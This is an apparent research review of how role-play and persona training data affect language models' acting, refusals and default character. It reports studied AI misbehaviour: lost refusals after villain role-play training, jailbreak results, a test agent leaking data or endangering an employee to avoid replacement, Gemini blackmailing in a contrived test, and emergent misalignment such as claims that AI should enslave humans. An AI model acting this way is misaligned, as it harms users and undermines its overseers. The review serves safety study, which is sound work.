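| Training data | Voice, LLaMA | Knowledge, LLaMA | Voice, ChatGLM2 | Knowledge, ChatGLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions in voice | 35.7 | 21.4 | 52.0 | 19.2 |
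| Questions about the character | 25.1 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 34.8 |
| Both | 32.9 | 38.1 | 50.5 | 34.1 |

Each part mainly taught what it contained. Adding the voice examples also raised LLaMA's knowledge score by ten points, but it did not raise ChatGLM2's. LLaMA was a base model and ChatGLM2 had already been instruction-tuned, so the voice examples may simply have taught LLaMA how to answer requests.

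Voice carried over to new characters much better than knowledge did. On ten characters that were not in the training data, the tuned LLaMA scored 41.3 for voice, compared with 23.2 for Alpaca. For knowledge it scored 25.7, about the same as Alpaca's 25.9. A trained model can imitate how a character speaks from a short description, but the description can't supply the events of the character's life.

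### Dialogue taken from novels

*CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took its dialogue from 771 well-known books. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the conversations, summarised the surrounding plot and wrote character profiles. The speech always comes from the book, but Claude inferred some of the actions and private thoughts.

Each training example assigns the model one character in a conversation. The context includes the scene, the profiles and the other characters' lines, but the loss covers only the messages of the model's own character. The researchers repeated this for every character, and varied the format and amount of background so that the model could handle different prompts. They trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct models and added Tülu 3 data to preserve general abilities.

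| | Character-LLM | RoleBench | CoSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 9 | 100 | 17,966 |
| Size | About 1,600 scenes per character | 168,093 answers | 29,798 conversations |
| Source of the dialogue | GPT-3.5, from biographies | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, from scripts and descriptions | Novelists, with some thoughts and actions by Claude |
| Main measure | Grades from GPT-3.5 | ROUGE-L and human comparisons | Flaws found by GPT-4o and human ratings |

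CoSER has less depth than its number of characters suggests. When preparing the data for further training, *OSPD* (2026) removed characters with thin profiles or fewer than five conversations, which left only 8,932.

The private thoughts were useful in training. On a test of predicting decisions by characters in novels, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.5% when trained with the thoughts and 59.9% when trained without them, compared with 61.1% for the original Llama model. Leaving out the thoughts made almost no difference to the larger model's score on this test, but lowered its acting score, described below, by three points.

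Higgs, a model trained on synthetic dialogue, scored slightly below Llama 3.1 70B, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that authentic dialogue is better training data than synthetic dialogue. But the gap is within the margin of error, and Higgs was built on the older Llama 3. The *RoleLLM* experiments suggest that authentic dialogue needs careful preparation, because a LLaMA model trained on raw script dialogue scored 8.1 on average, below the base model's 16.9.

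### Measuring acting

ROUGE-L suits tasks where a good answer has predictable wording. A character can respond to a question in many convincing ways, most of which share few words with the reference answer. A dull reply can score well by repeating common words, and a model that has memorized the book can score well by quoting it.

GPT-4, playing the character, wrote RoleBench's reference answers for voice. RoleBench also tested the same GPT-4 set-up, which had the highest average ROUGE-L score, 47.7. The commercial role-play service Character.AI scored 39.3 and the tuned LLaMA 36.2. But human reviewers preferred the tuned LLaMA to GPT-4 in 52.0% of comparisons, and Character.AI to GPT-4 in only 30.2%.

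CoSER's test asks a model to play every character in a scene from a book. GPT-4o compares the result with the original and lists flaws, such as speech that doesn't suit the character, with a severity from 1 to 5. The score on each of four aspects is

$$s = 100 - 5\sum_f v_f + 1.5\,n$$

where $v_f$ is the severity of flaw $f$ and $n$ is the length of the new conversation. The last term compensates for longer conversations having more room for mistakes. With ten messages and two flaws of severity 3 and 4, the score is 100 − 35 + 15 = 80.

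Human reviewers also rated seven models on 60 scenes, using a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model | GPT-4o's score | ROUGE-L | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER 70B | 59.1 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.2 | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| CoSER 8B | 56.5 | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| Abab7-preview | 54.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.2 | 11.8 | 3.1 |

ROUGE-L ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet just below GPT-3.5, although human reviewers gave Claude twice the rating. As a judge, GPT-4o has a different bias and ranks itself first. On the researchers' measure of agreement with human preferences, ROUGE-L scored 72.0%, GPT-4o 68.6%, and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger judge, 77.5%. But going by the average scores in the table, GPT-4o orders 18 of the 21 pairs of models as the human reviewers did, compared with 14 for ROUGE-L.

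Researchers still use CoSER's test with newer judges. *ACTOR* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.6-Luna as the judge and avoids comparing its scores with the original ones. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) criticise tests made of isolated questions. Their own test, *RMTBench*, instead uses more than 8,000 rounds of dialogue with 80 characters to check whether a model gives users what they want. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) proposes anonymous tests, which should make it harder for models to rely on memories of a famous character. *TRACE Bench* (2026) scores role-play with checklists.

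Models are especially likely to drift from their roles and contradict themselves in long conversations. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* describes rewarding models for consistency while they played a patient, a student or a chat partner. This training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

### Fewer refusals, especially from villains

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, measured how role-play training affects refusals. They trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for each English character in RoleBench. The average role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, while the refusal rate on 520 harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

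The role-play score barely measures acting, because it averages ROUGE-L for plain answers to general instructions and for answers to questions about the character, and leaves out RoleBench's measure of voice. The loss of refusals is much clearer, and it varied greatly by character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine model 94.0%.

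RoleBench gives every character largely the same general instructions, so the 70-point gap between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine comes mainly from how the answers are written. The gap is also far larger than the differences between seeds that Cao and colleagues found in other harmless training. The models seem to have learned something about a villain's attitude to rules from answers to harmless questions.

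RoleBench's data cleaning may explain part of the general decline. It removed every answer in which the model refused or mentioned being a language model, so the remaining examples show characters who answer whatever they are asked. The prompt for generating the in-voice answers also told the model never to reveal that it was an AI.

Some of the decline may be less dangerous than it looks. GPT-4o judged only whether an answer explicitly rejected the request, so a useless joke counted the same as detailed instructions. For example, the Gaston model replied that nobody drinks like Gaston when asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink. That is a bad answer to a possibly serious question, but it doesn't help anyone commit a poisoning.

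### SaRFT

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT), limits how far training can move the model on examples that seem risky for a particular character:

1. Take the original model and give it a system message with the character's profile. This is the role version.
2. Make an unsafe version by adding instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. Neither version requires training.
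3. For each training example, calculate how much more probable each version makes the answer than the original model does without a system message.
4. Mark the example as risky if the unsafe version raises the probability more than the role version does.
5. Train on all the examples as usual, with an added penalty for moving away from the original model on the risky ones.

The two scores for an example are

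$$s_{\text{role}} = \log P_{\text{role}} - \log P_{\text{original}} \qquad\qquad s_{\text{unsafe}} = \log P_{\text{unsafe}} - \log P_{\text{original}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of the example's answer, given its request, under the role version, the unsafe version or the original model. An example is risky if $s_{\text{role}} < s_{\text{unsafe}}$. Both scores subtract the same term, which cancels out in the comparison, so the rule only asks whether the answer is more probable under the unsafe prompt than under the role prompt.

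The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in R} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_i^{\text{trained}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual loss on the character's answers and $R$ is the set of risky examples. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the trained and original models give the same probabilities on example $i$ and grows as those probabilities differ more. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Zhao and colleagues chose it separately for each character. Risky examples remain in the usual loss, so the model still learns from them, but the penalty keeps its probabilities on them closer to the original model's.

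The rule marked 41.3% of Gaston's examples and 19.7% of Hawking's. Gaston's risky answers tended to be more abrasive and exaggerated than his other answers. Hawking's had fewer traces of his character.

Zhao and colleagues tested SaRFT on ten characters and three models. They also tried adding safety examples to the role-play data, as Bianchi and colleagues had done with general data. Refusal rates in the table are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and the jailbreak column shows averages over five attacks.

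| Training | Role-play score, Llama 3 8B | Refusals, Llama 3 8B | Refusals of jailbreaks, Llama 3 8B | Refusals, Qwen2.5 7B | Refusals, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 95.1% | 78.8% | 94.3% | 98.1% |
| Role-play examples only | 26.6 | 73.0% | 46.1% | 81.3% | 91.4% |
| With safety examples mixed in | 27.1 | 76.7% | 50.5% | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| SaRFT | 26.9 | 87.1% | 62.5% | 92.0% | 95.1% |

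SaRFT preserved many more refusals than plain training, with almost no loss in the role-play score. Adding safety examples helped only slightly in two models and made Gemma worse. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety examples only partly offset the damage from other harmless data. If the added refusals were in an ordinary assistant's voice, the model may also have learned to refuse as an assistant but not as Gaston, though the experiment does not test this.

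Much of SaRFT's benefit comes from the penalty rather than the choice of examples. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to a random set of the same size, Llama 3's refusal rate was 82.9%, a gain over plain training about 70% as large as SaRFT's. The choice of examples mattered more against jailbreaks, where the refusal rate with the random set was 46.4%, hardly better than with plain training.

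After plain role-play training with LoRA, which trains fewer parameters, Llama 3 refused 83.3% of harmful requests, compared with 73.0% after full training. SaRFT with LoRA raised this to 93.6% but slightly lowered the role-play score, from 27.6 to 26.4. Gemma, however, refused less after plain LoRA training than after full training.

ROSE steers a model away from what it would say under an unsafe prompt by adjusting token probabilities as the model writes, without further training. When applied to the Llama 3 models after plain role-play training, it restored refusals to 94.5% but lowered the role-play score to 23.7, leaving less than half of the gain from training.

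### Refusing in or out of character

A model playing a character can refuse a request in the character's voice, step out of the role, or switch to a separate assistant voice that remains available throughout. Refusing in character keeps the story going. After SaRFT, the Gaston model called the bleach question ridiculous and warned that drinking bleach is extremely dangerous. The answer is safe and still sounds somewhat like Gaston, but a judge that looks only for an explicit rejection could count it as a failure.

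Ignorance is another way to refuse in character. After a different kind of protective training, the Hawking model answered a request about making bullets by saying that a physicist knows nothing about firearms. Shao and colleagues use scenes of ignorance similarly, and argue that limiting a character's knowledge also makes misuse harder. But while this excuse is plausible when Beethoven is asked about Python, it is unconvincing when a chemist is asked about explosives.

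Refusing in character is harder when the character is a villain, because playing one faithfully may require contempt for the user's welfare. *RoleFUZZER* (2026) includes a test with an undead king who must stay menacing and reject all offers of friendship. If the user says the safeword "lantern", the model should calm or pause the scene "while staying lightly in character". The safeword lets the user interrupt the role without ending it. But it works only if the user knows the word and chooses to use it, so it can't replace the model's judgement about a harmful request.

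Stepping out of the role makes a refusal or warning unmistakable, which matters most when the user may be in real danger. It also breaks the fiction, and a model that does this whenever a scene turns dark would be useless for crime or horror stories. The Hawking model trained with SaRFT kept its ability to refuse the bullet request, but it refused in ordinary assistant language instead of Hawking's voice.

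The closest evidence on keeping an assistant voice comes from Li and colleagues, who tested training answers containing phrases such as "as an AI". In some experiments, each training prompt also gave the model the role of a tourist guide in Singapore. Without the phrases, adding this role raised Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers from 39.3% to 64.2%. With the phrases, the rate rose only from 3.1% to 4.5%. The role made little difference in Qwen2. In Mistral, it lowered the rate from 38.0% to 32.8% without the phrases but raised it from 24.0% to 26.0% with them.

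This suggests that a model can take on a role without losing its refusals if the training answers also remind it that it is an AI. But the guide was only a job title, and the answers were ordinary chatbot replies. Repeated reminders would spoil the portrayal of a character like Gaston. Developers could instead include conversations in which the character speaks normally and a separate assistant voice appears only when needed. None of these experiments compares that design with having the character refuse in its own voice, using the same characters and requests, so they can't establish which works better.

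### Role-play as a small part of a mix

Most of this evidence comes from small models trained mainly or entirely on role-play. Character-LLM trains a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each character. The models in Zhao and colleagues' study also learn one character each and have at most 9 billion parameters. A general assistant has to play many characters, return to its usual manner afterwards and keep its other skills.

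CoSER comes closer to that situation, with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on thousands of characters and Tülu 3 data. But its main experiments measure acting and don't vary the proportion of role-play. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) also combines CoSER data with other sources, but these mostly concern simulating people too.

The proportion of characters in each language does seem to matter. In *RoleLLM*, a bilingual model trained on five Chinese and 95 English characters averaged 37.2 on Chinese role-play, while one trained on five characters in each language averaged 43.9. The paper attributes the difference to the smaller share of distinctively Chinese expressions in the first mix.

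A small amount of role-play in a broad mix would probably weaken refusals less than training on Gaston alone, because the other examples would continue to train the model's usual behaviour. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, even a 0.6% sample of earlier data kept the model from forgetting much of its mathematics. Refusals may not hold up as well when a user asks the assistant to play a villain, since ordinary safety examples rarely include one.

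## How training examples shape the assistant's own persona

A model's assistant persona is the manner, values and account of itself that it shows by default, when nobody has given it a role. This persona comes from training, while a role comes from the prompt and lasts as long as the conversation. A model that plays Gaston in one conversation should go back to being an ordinary assistant in the next.

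Assistants with different personas can make the same decision. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B several personas and asked each version where to buy steroids. All of them declined, as did the original model, which said only that it couldn't help. A sarcastic version guessed that the user wanted to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a caring version gently suggested healthier approaches.

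Developers can teach a persona directly, with examples in which the assistant describes itself or shows traits they want it to have. They also teach one indirectly, often without meaning to, because every example answer suggests something about the assistant that gives it.

### Identity examples

The simplest direct way to shape the assistant's persona is to write examples of what it should say about itself. Tülu 3 includes 24 handwritten prompts that ask the model who it is, with answers that give its name and maker. Olmo 3 includes a similar small set. Since other companies' models wrote many of the other answers in the training data, a model trained without identity examples might well name the wrong maker.

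A few examples can teach the assistant its name because little else in the training data bears on what it is called. Its manner and values are harder to set with so few examples, since hundreds of thousands of other answers also display them.

Teaching a model its name can also give it traits that the developers didn't write into the training examples. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Similarly, a model that learns its own name may pick up whatever its pretraining text said about the assistant of that name.

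### Open Character Training

AI companies train their assistants' characters but have not published the full method. Maiya and colleagues built an open version:

1. People write a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous persona includes a willingness to joke about its own imperfections.
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system message and answers a set of prompts in character. The prompts come from LIMA and from a new collection that bears on the constitution.
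3. The student model answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains it to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
4. The student writes about itself. It answers ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each.
5. It also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, playing both sides with the same persona.
6. SFT trains it for one pass on these 12,000 transcripts.

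The researchers applied this to 11 personas and to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The last three steps should fill in details that a short constitution leaves out. For example, Llama with a nonchalant persona expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

To check whether the persona had become the model's default, Maiya and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts with added instructions to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each answer. When only a system message had set the persona, the models often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained personas were the most robust on average.

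In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the intended persona in the second answer, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

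This is the closest the study comes to isolating what SFT examples contribute, because the full method combines them with preference training. SFT clearly helped, but no model was trained on 12,000 ordinary in-character conversations instead, so the gain may come from extra practice with the persona rather than from self-description in particular.

Maiya and colleagues also measured the models' preferences without asking about them. In a system message, they gave a model two traits from a list of about 150 and instructed it to adopt one without revealing which. Another model then judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to give each trait a score like those used to rank chess players.

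Training raised the scores of traits in the constitution and lowered those of opposite traits that the constitution never mentioned. It also made the three models more alike. The average correlation between their trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training with a constitution about love for all living beings. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so how it interpreted each trait may have influenced the result. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend human raters.

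The models mostly kept their general abilities. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 65.3 with the loving persona, and to 53.9 with a malicious one whose constitution calls for misleading advice. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to below 48 with both of the benign personas tested, although Maiya and colleagues see notable losses only with the malicious persona.

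### Documents followed by chat examples

Chat examples show what an assistant does but can leave open why it does it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on a different set of documents about the assistant's values. One set explained the assistant's taste in cheese by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy then favoured cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American opinions.

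Li and colleagues used the same approach on a more serious problem. In their test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has the chance to leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on documents that explain why an assistant should accept replacement, and then on single-exchange chats, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Training without the documents, on chats that included the assistant's reasoning, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. When the number of these chats was raised to as many as 80,000, Qwen3 nearly matched its result with the documents. The documents therefore greatly reduced the amount of chat data needed, but they may matter less to a developer who has plenty.

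In 2026, Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a document listing positive traits and used it to generate two kinds of data. The first was text that imitated pretraining data, such as forum threads and research papers, and described a Gemini with those traits. The second was chats in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, with part of the document in its system message, answered requests for difficult advice. The team removed that system message before training.

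The chats improved behaviour on all four safety tests, which, unlike the training data, involved several turns, tools or a hostile user. The documents helped on most tests and often added to the effect of the chats. But the model trained on them learned to list the intended values before it learned to act on them reliably, and early versions of the documents severely damaged its other abilities. The team suspects that it helped to start from a model that had only been pretrained, because it had no chat skills for the documents to erase. The synthetic chats covered few kinds of request, which also harmed other abilities, and mixing in ordinary SFT data helped to limit that harm.

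The chats also taught unintended habits. To encourage caution, the team wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" If too many examples have the form "in situation X, show trait Y", training can lower the loss just by making the model always show Y.

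The team responded by checking the whole dataset. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring patterns, software merges the lists, and another model counts how often each pattern occurs. Two patterns each appeared in more than 20% of the examples: opening with emotional validation, and opening with a direct verdict on the user's premise. Removing the examples that opened with validation cut such openings in the model's answers from 26% to 20%. The team had suspected that these openings were linked to confirming users' delusions, but the model confirmed delusions as often as before, which shows that training can alter a persona without changing a safety score.

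### Narrow examples with broad effects

Training can also change a persona when none of the examples are about the assistant. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained unexplained security flaws. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a bored user look for expired medicine. The researchers first reported this effect in 2025 and call it emergent misalignment.

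Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training the model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure answers did not cause it either when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to express. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so this effect differs from the loss of refusals that harmless training data can cause.

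Training data other than code has also produced the effect, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and number sequences from a model told to be evil. Those sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The effect was strongest when the test question resembled the training data in format. A base model trained on insecure code also showed it, so earlier training as an assistant isn't necessary.

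Researchers still dispute how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein instead used 240 unfinished sentences and had a judge score the completions from 0 to 10. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, each trained twice with different seeds. They counted the effect only if a model trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code.

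Only two of the 12 models showed the effect in both runs. After training on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower, and Qwen3 235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three other models showed the effect in one run. Larger models were more susceptible, so experiments on small open models may be a poor guide to the largest ones.

The two studies also disagree about whether stopping training early is enough to prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved the models at intervals and looked for the last version with no significant misalignment. In the seven runs where the effect appeared, that version had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so they recommend stopping early. Betley and colleagues had judged that this would not be enough, because coding performance kept improving in their runs while misalignment grew. In both studies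 the model learned most of the task first, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the task a developer is willing to lose. A version with no significant misalignment may also still have some, too little for the test to detect.

Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Others had reported that a little good data quickly reverses it, but this recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges score identical answers. The basic effect is well established in some large models, but a single percentage means little unless the reader knows which questions and judge were used.

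### Persona vectors

If narrow data can change a persona this way, developers need a warning before they train. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. As *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) summarises the method, researchers compare the model's activations under two opposite system messages:

$$v_{\text{evil}} = \bar{h}_{\text{evil message}} - \bar{h}_{\text{kind message}}$$

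Each $\bar{h}$ is an average over many answers. The refusal direction is calculated in the same way. Training on bad examples from a narrow domain moves a model along $v_{\text{evil}}$ in general, which could account for emergent misalignment.

Anthropic proposed using the vectors to screen data before training. A developer runs the candidate answers through the model before training it on them, and measures how far their activations lie along a trait's vector, compared with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the candidate answers lie much further along the vector for flattery, training on them will probably make the model more flattering, even if no single answer looks suspicious. The method is limited because a developer has to name a trait before building a vector for it.

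Related findings suggest that such shifts are partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on particular test questions before narrow training to predict its scores on those questions afterward. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately trained misaligned models had three of their five highest-ranked internal components in common.

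### Swapping answers and deleting them

Deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. It should have been effective, because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* had traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and SFT together. The same team's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, examines why filtering falls short.

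Three traits of Gemini were studied. The first is date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarise recent documents. The second is blackmailing someone in a highly contrived test. The third is expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The team took 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 mix and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the teacher that wrote the answers. The model showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when trained on the original Olmo answers. Using answers by two other teachers also made a difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to the Olmo prompts, whichever teacher wrote the answers.

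The team next looked for the examples responsible. The answers to 734 prompts mentioned dates, and 540 prompts led to role-play. For each group, they either replaced the answers with another teacher's or deleted the prompts. The table simplifies the results for date confusion to whether the trait was clearly present. The third column is an invented score, explained below.

| Answers to date prompts | Answers to other prompts | Invented score | Date confusion |
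|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 4 + 2 = 6 | Yes |
| Deleted | Gemini | 0 + 2 = 2 | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | −4 + 2 = −2 | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | 4 − 2 = 2 | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo | 0 − 2 = −2 | No |

Changing the teacher on 7% of the prompts could make the trait appear or disappear, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The same was true for blackmail with the role-play prompts, which made up 5% of the total.

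The invented score shows how this is possible. Suppose that the trait appears if the total score is above zero. Gemini's answers to date prompts add 4, and its other answers add 2 because they contain milder or related behaviour. Deleting the date prompts leaves a total of 2, so the trait still appears. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's, which subtract 4, also shows the model what to do instead and brings the total to −2, so the trait does not appear.

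The results for blackmail are less clear-cut, because almost every swap the team tried affected it, including one that used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts where a model had refused. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to treat the test as role-play, and that the role-play examples pass on this tendency. But other examples evidently affect blackmail too. The model trained on Olmo data also noticed the opportunity for blackmail less often, so it may have behaved well partly because it was less capable.

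The team began with seven possible reasons why filters fail. Their experiments count against several of them, at least for blackmail and date confusion.

| Possible reason | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible |
| Hidden signals pass between a teacher and student that began training from the same parameters | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash did not |
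| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts a Gemini persona learned in pretraining | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behave differently |
| The model infers from the remaining answers that its persona has the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the right behaviour unspecified | Unlikely, because the same prompts gave both outcomes |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answer | Unlikely for the same reason |
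| Pretraining fixes the trait permanently | Unlikely, because other teachers' answers removed it |

Two explanations remain, and they are hard to tell apart. The model may generalise from many slight instances of a behaviour, or it may infer what kind of writer would give such answers. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which is consistent with both explanations.

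### The persona selection model

The second explanation is part of a broader theory that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call the persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, because predicting text often requires predicting what its author or a person in it would say. Training on chats then narrows down which character the assistant is. *The Persona Selection Model* describes each training example as evidence: characters who would probably have given that answer become more likely, and others less so. Written as a formula, this is

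$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

where $c$ is a possible character, $D$ is the training data, and $P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$ is the probability that the character would give answer $y_i$ to request $x_i$.

Emergent misalignment fits this theory well. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious assistant more probable. Writing flaws that the user asked for is merely obliging, which matches the control experiment. The theory also fits a result in which a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States had 38 states. The role-play study of 95 characters fits too, since training on harmless answers in a villain's voice made the model stop refusing many requests.

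The main objection is that the theory explains such results too easily after the fact. In a discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, one reader argued that most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so supporters could also have claimed success if the training had left GPT-4o's values unchanged. An author replied that the examples look deliberate, because the flaws appear for no apparent reason, and that the theory would have had difficulty explaining the opposite result for bird names. The reader agreed that the bird example was harder to reinterpret but disputed that the code looks deliberately flawed, since programmers sometimes give every user full access to a file just to get rid of an error.

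The formula shows that malice can be the likelier explanation even if malicious programmers are much rarer than careless ones. Suppose they are a hundred times rarer but twice as likely to write each answer in the dataset. After ten such answers, the evidence favours malice by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and the odds of malice become about ten to one. But taken literally, the formula also predicts near-total misalignment after a small part of the 6,000 examples. GPT-4o gave bad answers to only a minority of questions, and most open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests showed no consistent effect. Where the effect did appear, it was usually after the model had learned most of the task. The theory gives a plausible direction of change but is little help in predicting its size or timing.

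The theory's explanation of the Gemini results is similarly loose. After date prompts are deleted, the model could still infer the same character from thousands of other answers, whereas swapped answers are evidence for a different character. But the arithmetic in the table works just as well without assuming any character. The three traits also responded differently to a change of teacher, so the model did not simply adopt or reject one complete Gemini persona. Marks and colleagues never claim that the assistant is a single consistent character, which makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute.

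### The Assistant Axis

Looking inside models provides a test that depends less on interpreting behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and also answer as themselves. They averaged the activations for each role and then took a difference:

$$a = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

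The result, $a$, is the Assistant Axis. In all three models, it lay close to the direction along which the roles varied most. Roles such as evaluator and consultant were near the assistant's end, and roles such as bard and ghost were near the other. Pushing a model away from the assistant's end made it more likely to take on a role completely. For example, Qwen gave itself a birthplace in Brazil when playing an economist.

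The axis is also meaningful in base models, as the persona selection model predicts. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models completed "My job is to" with descriptions of helpful professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often. This suggests that training on chats builds the assistant partly from human characters learned in pretraining. The experiment doesn't show which SFT examples do this, because the researchers did not vary the training data.

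SFT and the later stages also leave the persona only loosely fixed. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant's end when helping with code or writing but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message. Models further from the assistant's end were more likely to answer a harmful question that followed. Distance was only part of the explanation, since the angel and demon personas were about equally far away but the demon gave more harmful answers.

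Lu and colleagues could limit this drift without retraining. At several layers, they adjusted each activation $h$ as follows:

$$h' = h - \hat{a}\,\min(h \cdot \hat{a} - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is a minimum position along it. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds 3 to an activation at 2 and leaves one at 6 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

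### Pretraining text about AI

If chat training selects from characters the model learned in pretraining, changing the pretraining text about AI should change the assistant. Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and a second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving badly for the other. They then told each model in a prompt that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

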